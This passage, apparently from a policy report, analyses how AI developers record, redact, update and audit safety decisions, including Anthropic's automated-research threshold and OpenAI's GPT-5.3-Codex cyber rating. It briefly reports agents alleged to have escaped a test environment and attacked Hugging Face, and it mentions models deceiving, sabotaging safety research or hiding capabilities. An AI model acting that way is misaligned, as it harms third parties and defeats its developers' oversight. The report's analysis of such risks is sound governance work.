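METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. That is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji on Slack.

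Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, concluded without seeing the unredacted assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how one reads three parts of the threshold's definition.

The definition does not specify how to treat uncertainty. Tarnwood's rule uses the upper end of the interval. Under such a rule, a result of 1.9 with an upper end of 2.8 would count as crossing the threshold, but it would not if the rule used the central estimate.

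The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been relatively slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest extended period. If the index rose by 10 points a year on average but by 12.5 points a year in its fastest period, a new pace of 20 points a year would be double the average but only 1.6 times the fastest pace.

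Whether the threshold is met also depends on how much of the increase comes from AI. Suppose the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would now be about 1.2, because other causes supplied the remaining 0.2. The current rate is then only 1.7 times what Anthropic would expect without AI, and it would have to reach 2.4 to be double. Cotra's summary of the rule compares the current rate only with the fastest earlier rate. On METR's central figures, Anthropic could therefore have said in October, without contradiction, that it had observed a doubling over its earlier pace but had not met the threshold.

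Outsiders could not settle any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This argument is stronger here than for most thresholds, since evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show others how to speed it up.

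The public record of released models would not have been enough either, because the sustained acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could explain the scores by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic had published estimates of the speed-up in two earlier system cards, of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, so readers could have seen the number rising but could not have checked it.

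### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus contained its clearest statements about the threshold. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
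| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, so the threshold was met through acceleration.

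A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will decide late. But METR could examine the data behind an observed acceleration, whereas the public has very little to judge a forecast by. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that METR could not share.

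Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the company's safety documents would have known that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but not that the company had met it. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

### What meeting the threshold required

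The policy contains a list of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious, perhaps unconventional research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models, which it calls "eyes on everything";
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test whether its own audits can be fooled;
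- make its internal testers better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined;
- publish its progress in Risk Reports that at least one disinterested outside expert reviews.

The policy sets no deadline for any of these. Some of the detail is in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone, are much stricter. They would require a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. They would also probably require controls that the company's own chief executive could not bypass.

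The determination did not by itself require Anthropic to delay anything, because that duty depends on what the company knows about its competitors.

The policy is also unclear about when some of these duties start. Anthropic must obtain an external review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But a doubling in the pace of progress is a property of the company's research as a whole, and Anthropic met the threshold because of models it had not yet finished. It is therefore hard to say whether any existing model is "highly capable" and whether the duty to obtain a review has begun. The rules on delay are slightly broader and also cover a highly capable model that the company will "imminently develop". Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating which duties it considers active.

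On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That reason is close to the concern behind the threshold, but it does not establish that the determination led to the pause. Anthropic may have acted under its general promise to consider pausing in cases the policy does not list, or for reasons unrelated to the policy. Pausing general releases also does not, on its own, limit how the company uses its models internally, where automated research happens.

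Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but the current policy is still version 3.4, from July. The definition of the threshold and the list of planned measures have therefore not changed since the company met the threshold.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI applied its threshold to a finished model that customers could use the same day. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the first launch OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level, as it had done with biological risks in 2025. Sam Altman was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only the post would think OpenAI had established that the model reached the threshold.

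The decision came with extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details. Automatic monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model less capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI also ran a trusted-access scheme for the more advanced abilities. These measures mainly target people who want to misuse the model.

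Five days after the release, Fortune reported an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. It concerned a different danger, that the model itself might act against OpenAI's intentions. According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which is illegal under California's SB 53.

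OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to work alone for long periods.

| Type of model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
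|---|---|---|
| High for cyberattacks, without long-range autonomy | Extra safeguards required | Not required |
| High for cyberattacks, with long-range autonomy | Extra safeguards required | Extra safeguards required |

If GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed the safeguards on either reading, so the two readings give different answers only if the model lacked it. In the system card, OpenAI said the model could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". But it also compared the model to a colleague whom the user can steer along the way, so the ability to do long tasks does not necessarily show long-range autonomy. Determining whether the model had long-range autonomy requires a definition of the term and a test result.

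OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of its plans after an hour is less likely to do serious damage on its own. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published the interpretation along with the release it permitted, and nobody outside the company could have checked the model against it beforehand. The Midas Project's complaint would have been much weaker if OpenAI had published the same sentence months earlier.

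No ruling or penalty over the February release is publicly known, and only the state attorney general could sue for a penalty under SB 53. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Those models belonged to the Astra family. Before the release, OpenAI had warned that Astra might reach Critical, the level above High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities*.

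California has sued OpenAI over a different event. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns events in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping their test environment. The complaint's caption cites the state's older unfair-competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour are supposed to prevent this kind of attack. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed those safeguards, but it makes the February dispute harder to dismiss as a disagreement about wording.

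### What a better record would have held

An outsider can reconstruct more of Anthropic's case than of OpenAI's, mostly because Anthropic gave METR access. Without METR, nobody outside the company would know that the private August estimate was so close to 2. OpenAI documented the consequences better, since it listed the safeguards against misuse when it released the model, while Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold and left the implications for later.

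| Question | Anthropic, automated research | OpenAI, cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Where could the public learn of the crossing? | In an amendment to a prospectus | In the system card, on the day of release |
| How firm was the evidence? | A forecast, with the details withheld | No definitive evidence; a precaution |
| Which words left room? | "Expect", "plausible" and the choice of baseline | The condition for extra safeguards |
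| What remains unknown? | The forecast, and which duties have begun | Whether the model had long-range autonomy |

OpenAI could have avoided most of its dispute with a complete rule, written before it tested the model. An invented version might read:

> A model that we treat as High for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before release, unless it completes fewer than 2 in 20 unattended eight-hour tasks. We will publish the result in the system card.

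People could dispute the choice of 2 in 20, but anyone could tell whether a release had followed the rule. The system card would also have to list safeguards against misbehaviour separately from those against misuse, because a combined list makes it hard to see that some are missing.

Anthropic needed to record a forecast without giving away its methods. A ratio with a range would probably have revealed little that a competitor could use. Again with invented numbers, the company could have written:

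> We expect our models to improve 2.3 times as fast in 2027 as in their fastest period without significant help from AI, with a range of 1.7 to 3.1. That is 2.1 times the pace we would expect in 2027 without such help. Two of the nine researchers we consulted think both figures are too high. We will compare this forecast with the results by 31 January 2028.

This would show which baselines Anthropic used and how close the decision was, and outsiders could later check whether the forecast was accurate. The record should also list the duties that began on the day of the determination, with an owner and a date for each. Anthropic had months to prepare that list, since its estimate was already just below 2 in August.

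## Publishing, withholding, updating and keeping the records

A developer usually writes one full record and prepares shorter or redacted versions for other readers. Anthropic has one of the most finely graded systems. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Risk Report that the executives approved. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text, all staff with ordinary security clearance see a minimally redacted version, and the public sees a more heavily redacted one. Any outside reviewers get a text with only the redactions Anthropic has to make for legal reasons.

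The EU's regulator also receives more than California's. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office receives the full safety framework and the full Model Report, with cuts to the report only where national security laws require them. California's SB 53 lets developers keep the unredacted framework to themselves and send the state only incident reports and summaries about internal use. EU officials can therefore compare the public framework with the full one, but California officials would first have to obtain the full text some other way.

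### What a developer may cut

SB 53's redaction rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's *General Business Law section 1421* repeats them almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California and New York | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | Framework and transparency reports, with cuts | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Risk Report, with cuts |
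| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and possibly others |
| Must it disclose each cut? | Yes, with the type of cut and the reason, as far as secrecy allows | No | Yes; it aims to add a brief reason |
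| How long must it keep the full text? | Five years for whatever it cut | Ten years after market launch for technical documentation; five years for incident records | No period stated |

The state laws allow only cuts that are "necessary" on one of the listed grounds, whereas Anthropic's list is open-ended. In both cases, the developer is the first to judge whether a cut is justified. The duty to explain a cut is also limited, because a developer can shorten the explanation if a full one would reveal the secret.

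A useful label shows how the missing text affects the conclusion, which none of these rules requires. Tarnwood, the invented developer, might write:

> We removed 120 words on how users disguise an attack as maintenance work, for public safety reasons. The removed evidence makes us less confident in our filters.

Without the last sentence, a reader can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the company's conclusion or weakens it.

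SB 53 doesn't specify when its five-year retention period begins. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers keep an unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years. A developer that sold a model for four years would have had to keep the protocol for nine. Under SB 53, if the period runs from publication, the developer could delete the text one year after withdrawing the same model. Tarnwood could avoid most of these calculations by keeping every record for ten years after it stops selling a model.

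### When a report is "significantly redacted"

Anthropic calls a Risk Report significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, and if someone who reads only the public version therefore cannot meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this test. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a significantly redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can request a review of any other report.

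The test sensibly depends on how important the missing information is, since one number can matter more than ten pages of method. In August 2026, for example, the public Risk Report did not include Anthropic's central estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's progress.

Outsiders can't apply the test because they don't know what Anthropic removed. Anthropic relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. Until July 2026 that group included all staff with ordinary clearance, but now it must include only at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it made the change because some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

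The change is reasonable as a security measure, since each extra reader could leak the text or have it stolen. But it weakens the check. 200 readers are 10 percent of a company of 2,000 people, but only 2.5 percent of a company of 8,000. The policy doesn't say how Anthropic chooses the readers. If most of them worked on the report, few would be likely to challenge it.

### Secrecy and private access

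The argument for secrecy is strongest when a detail would help an attacker. If Tarnwood published the disguised requests that got past its filters, criminals could copy them until it fixed the problem. Publishing commercial secrets, by contrast, mainly harms the company. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) left out text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, but left out commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify disclosure.

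A developer can show withheld details to reviewers privately. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave the redacted text to its internal Stress-Testing Team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR, and asked the team and METR whether the cuts were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes similar access to the February 2026 Risk Report. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see.

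Giving a few vetted reviewers private access largely addresses the worry about attackers, because it adds little risk. It only partly addresses doubts about the company, because the public sees the reviewers' opinion but not the evidence, and nobody else can catch a mistake the reviewers miss. Private access works well for the exact wording of an attack but less well for the main figure behind a conclusion, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's pace showed.

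Some redactions are also needed only for a time. Once Tarnwood's filters block the disguised requests, it has little reason to keep them secret. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's policy requires a developer to restore redacted text when the reason for removing it no longer applies, so Tarnwood should set a date to review each redaction.

### What forces an update

A record can go out of date because the model changes, because people learn something new about the model, or because time passes. The main instruments handle these cases differently.

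| Trigger | EU Code | California and New York | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed public model | Model Report by launch; updated report before a deliberate material change goes on sale | Transparency report by deployment, if the model is new or substantially modified | Separate analysis on release, if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly |
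| More capable internal model | Lighter tests during development; no Model Report until launch | Any assessment goes into the next internal-use summary, normally quarterly | Separate analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
| New evidence on safeguards | Updated Model Report within a reasonable time, if it undermines the case for accepting the risk | No specific deadline | Usually the next Risk Report |
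| Incident | Updated Model Report, if it undermines that case | Incident report; no specific duty to update other documents | No specific deadline |
| Calendar | Model Report every six months for the most capable models; framework assessment every 12 months | Framework review every year | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Changed framework | To the AI Office within five business days | Published with a justification within 30 days | Published by the day it takes effect |

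Under the Code, near misses and incidents at other companies can be reasons to update a Model Report. If criminals used a rival's similar model to take over a hospital network by a route Tarnwood had dismissed, Tarnwood would have to reconsider its own report. Better testing methods can also be a reason, so Tarnwood's improved tools would have been a good reason to update the report on a model already on sale.

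A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model and the tools it can use haven't changed, if a more capable model will go on sale within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. When it updates a Model Report, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It can take up to 15 more business days under the same conditions as for a first report.

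California's SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change it has made to its framework. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) describes a framework that developers must have "updated within 30 days of any material change", which could be read to mean that a new danger also triggers the deadline. Under the statute, a developer that leaves an outdated framework unchanged has until its yearly review. California and New York also differ on internal-use summaries. In California a developer can set its own reasonable alternative to the quarterly schedule, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.

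### Periodic reports and release reports

A report written for each release is available when readers first need it, but its writers often face a launch deadline and focus on one model. Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to stay useful for several months. In July 2026 it began writing each report as of a fixed coverage date, so that the writers would not have to make last-minute changes.

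A periodic report also gives a company a reason to revisit old claims. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used the August 2026 report to disclose the gap in its filters on contractors' chats and to downgrade its February verdict. A system card for a new model might never have mentioned the problem. thezvi was sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Williams and Freund also value the reports for transparency, despite their doubts about self-assessment.

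The main disadvantage is delay. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the August report's coverage date, 15 July, fell before the release of Opus 5. If a safeguard failed on 16 July and Anthropic took the full six months to publish its next report, readers might not learn of the failure until mid-February 2027, seven months later. The policy's separate analyses wouldn't necessarily reveal it sooner, because they are triggered by more capable or riskier models, not by failed safeguards.

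The EU Code combines the two approaches by requiring a Model Report at launch and then regular updates. That would suit Tarnwood, which has few models. A company with a dozen might also need a single report covering all of them, since one weakness in security or staff access could affect every model.

### Thresholds and incidents

A crossed threshold is a finding about what a model can do, while an incident is an event in which something went wrong. Tarnwood's model crossed the threshold in a test on a copy of a hospital network, which required a freeze and a decision but no incident report. An incident, such as someone's death, can also involve a model that is below every threshold.

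California defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Mayer Brown (2025) lists three: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the fourth as unauthorised tampering with a model that causes serious harm.

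The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets much shorter deadlines than California does. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm.

| | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 72 hours |
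| Clock starts | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | When it discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | The developer may amend its report | The developer may amend its report |

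Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. In the EU, the first report must cover:

- the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role;
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do.

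The final report adds any related patterns, such as earlier near misses, and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. If the company doesn't know something yet, it must record that. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

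Suppose a thief has copied the weights of Tarnwood's unreleased model from an employee's laptop but hasn't used them. The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so Tarnwood has five days to report it. In California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, Tarnwood may not have to report the theft until it causes serious harm. It would still be wise to tell the state earlier, so that the state can prepare before anyone is hurt.

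A developer can't gather all this information after an incident. The Code warns that the relevant records are often scattered, and that the company may have lost or overwritten them before it learns of the incident. Tarnwood therefore needs to decide in advance which logs to keep.

Outsiders may later ask what a company disclosed about an incident and how it investigated. In a follow-up letter about security incidents involving Anthropic's models, Rep. Casar asked which events the company had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). He also asked which models and period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether the three incidents it found were the only ones, and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. The states' four-item form would cover almost none of this.

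The public will see only some of the information about incidents. California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual incident report by 1 January 2027, and New York's office follows a year later. Both reports use anonymised information.

### Version numbers, redlines and reasons

Good version control lets readers see what a company had promised on a given date. Under the Code, each updated framework or Model Report must have a version number, a date and a change log explaining how and why the document changed. Anthropic also publishes redlines, which mark the exact words it added or removed.

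A redline helps because a company's summary of its own changes can understate them. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of two updates to its policy significantly changed the substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged that one involved "some substantive changes". Readers can use the redline to judge which description is fairer. Anthropic's page offered no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite in which it dropped its promise about absolute risk. A redline of a rewrite would be hard to read, but a table showing what happened to each old promise would have helped.

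Old goals are also worth keeping on record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has finished or changed, so anyone can compare them with the results. One goal, set in February 2026, was to have internal testing by 1 January 2027 that could find as many ways around Anthropic's filters as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October.

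A log should also record failures to follow the policy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in October 2024, it listed four. For example, one set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In three of the four cases, Anthropic's response included changing or clarifying the rule, such as extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but readers could judge it only because Anthropic had published both the failure and the change.

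Tarnwood's log has a column for whether each change makes the framework stricter. All the entries are invented.

| Version and date | Change | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1 January 2027 | First version | New legal duties | — |
| 1.1, 5 April 2027 | The hospital test must use the improved tools; the threshold stays at 50% | They raised the same model's score from 11 to 23 of 40 | Stricter |
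| 1.2, 14 June 2027 | Nobody may keep model weights on a laptop | A security firm copied a dummy file from one | Stricter |
| 1.3, 20 September 2027 | Fourteen named hospital security teams may skip repeat account checks | The checks delayed urgent repairs; one engineer objected | Looser |

The last column makes it easier to notice a series of small relaxations that each seem reasonable at the time. Tarnwood also keeps every old version online, because anyone checking whether it kept its commitments for a release needs the version that applied on that day.

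## Checking the records

A regulator, journalist or customer who reads the records of Tarnwood, the invented developer, can check whether they cover everything the rules require, whether they are true, whether staff follow the plans they describe, and whether other people would accept the risks the company takes. Each needs a separate check, because a complete document can be false, staff can ignore plans that were described truthfully, and a company can follow its own rules exactly and still take a risk that few other people would accept.

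| Question | How to answer it | What a checker might do at Tarnwood |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document complete? | Compare it with a list of required items | Check that the framework covers SB 53's ten topics |
| Is it true? | Compare it with the underlying evidence, or repeat the test | Reread the 40 transcripts behind the score of 23 |
| Did the company follow it? | Compare it with logs, dates and signatures | Check that staff lost access to the model within four hours on 4 March |
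| Is the risk acceptable? | Judge the argument and the harm that could remain | Ask hospitals and outside experts whether a 50 percent threshold is low enough |

Anyone who has the document can check whether it is complete, but checking whether it is true or whether staff followed it usually requires access to the company. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how much danger society will tolerate, which an auditor has no special authority to decide.

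### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed attempt to score the frameworks themselves. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against stated limits, reducing them, and governance.

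Each criterion receives one of seven marks from 0 to 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the subject, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can challenge the scores.

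Anthropic came first with an overall score of 34 percent, the average of its four component scores (26, 21, 41 and 49). OpenAI scored 33 percent, the median was 18 and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by adopting clauses that others already use. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 percent and the best existing clauses together would score 75.

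The frameworks were weakest in these areas:

- **Unknown dangers.** No company scored above 10 percent for looking for kinds of risk that are not already on its list.
- **Limits on risk.** Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it will accept.
- **Loss of control.** The median was 6 percent for processes that would show a model is safe from this danger.
- **Independent checks.** Seven companies scored 0 for internal audit. All twelve scored 0 for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

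Some of these scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The current version would probably score above 0 for non-interference, because it lets outside reviewers publish anything except confidential information, but would probably lose points for dropping the promise to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so their scores may be out of date too.

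The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53, because the policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic's score therefore doesn't show how many of its commitments California could enforce.

### Grading nine companies

The index covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to governance. The Future of Life Institute gave the experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Readers can see the evidence, but the institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

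| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI score for the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | F | F | Not scored |

Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with an average of 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Assuming all seven reviewers graded all six areas and the areas counted equally, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

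The choice of indicators and reviewers also affects the result. One indicator is whether a company engaged with the institute's survey, and five of the nine companies submitted answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who let people download their models, because those customers can add their own safety controls. That complaint may be fair for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

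### Good wording and good practice

Scores based on documents can reward a company for promises it doesn't keep. SaferAI gave xAI 75 percent for its commitment to publish information about risks. xAI had promised to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of its framework had set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks at release. The final framework, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

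A company with strong safeguards can score poorly if it doesn't describe them. Amazon got the highest mark for security, 74 percent, partly because it wrote nearly three pages on the subject and named its encryption standards. The researchers acknowledge that they could check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. They also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

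Direct tests of safeguards can give very different results from framework scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40 percent for the safeguards against misuse described in their frameworks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers did not break the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. The frameworks were older than the models, and another team might have broken all four. But a reader who relied on the scores would have expected Google's safeguards to be about as good as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

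Scoring is more useful for noticing when a company weakens its promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August xAI wrote only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, and its score fell. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, described similar changes in companies' promises to pause in an interview for Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). She said that Anthropic and OpenAI had attached conditions to theirs, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". Checkers can find such changes without access to a company, as long as someone has kept the old documents.

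### What outside reviewers do

Anthropic has unusually detailed rules for choosing the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice.

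The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They identify key claims they disagree with and recommend ways to reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions, including whether Anthropic has reasonably balanced its interests against the public's and whether the redacted text matters to any of their disagreements. Their review is therefore relevant to both the accuracy of the report and the acceptability of the risk.

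Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then, so a critical review would usually come too late to affect their decision. Anthropic wants to move towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Reviews can also take much longer than 30 days. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research about twelve weeks after the report, which is nearly as long as the shortest interval between two Risk Reports.

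About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer could confirm that the Trust received a Risk Report without considering whether the report's conclusions were right.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk. A signatory can skip this if its model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

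The Code also requires someone inside the company, such as the head of internal audit, to assure the board that the risk processes are adequate, with help from external auditors where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute compared the Code with companies' 2025 frameworks and found no mention of internal or external audit functions in Meta's or xAI's.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a team that spends months attacking its models or a firm that reads its policies for a week.

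### Independence, pay and access

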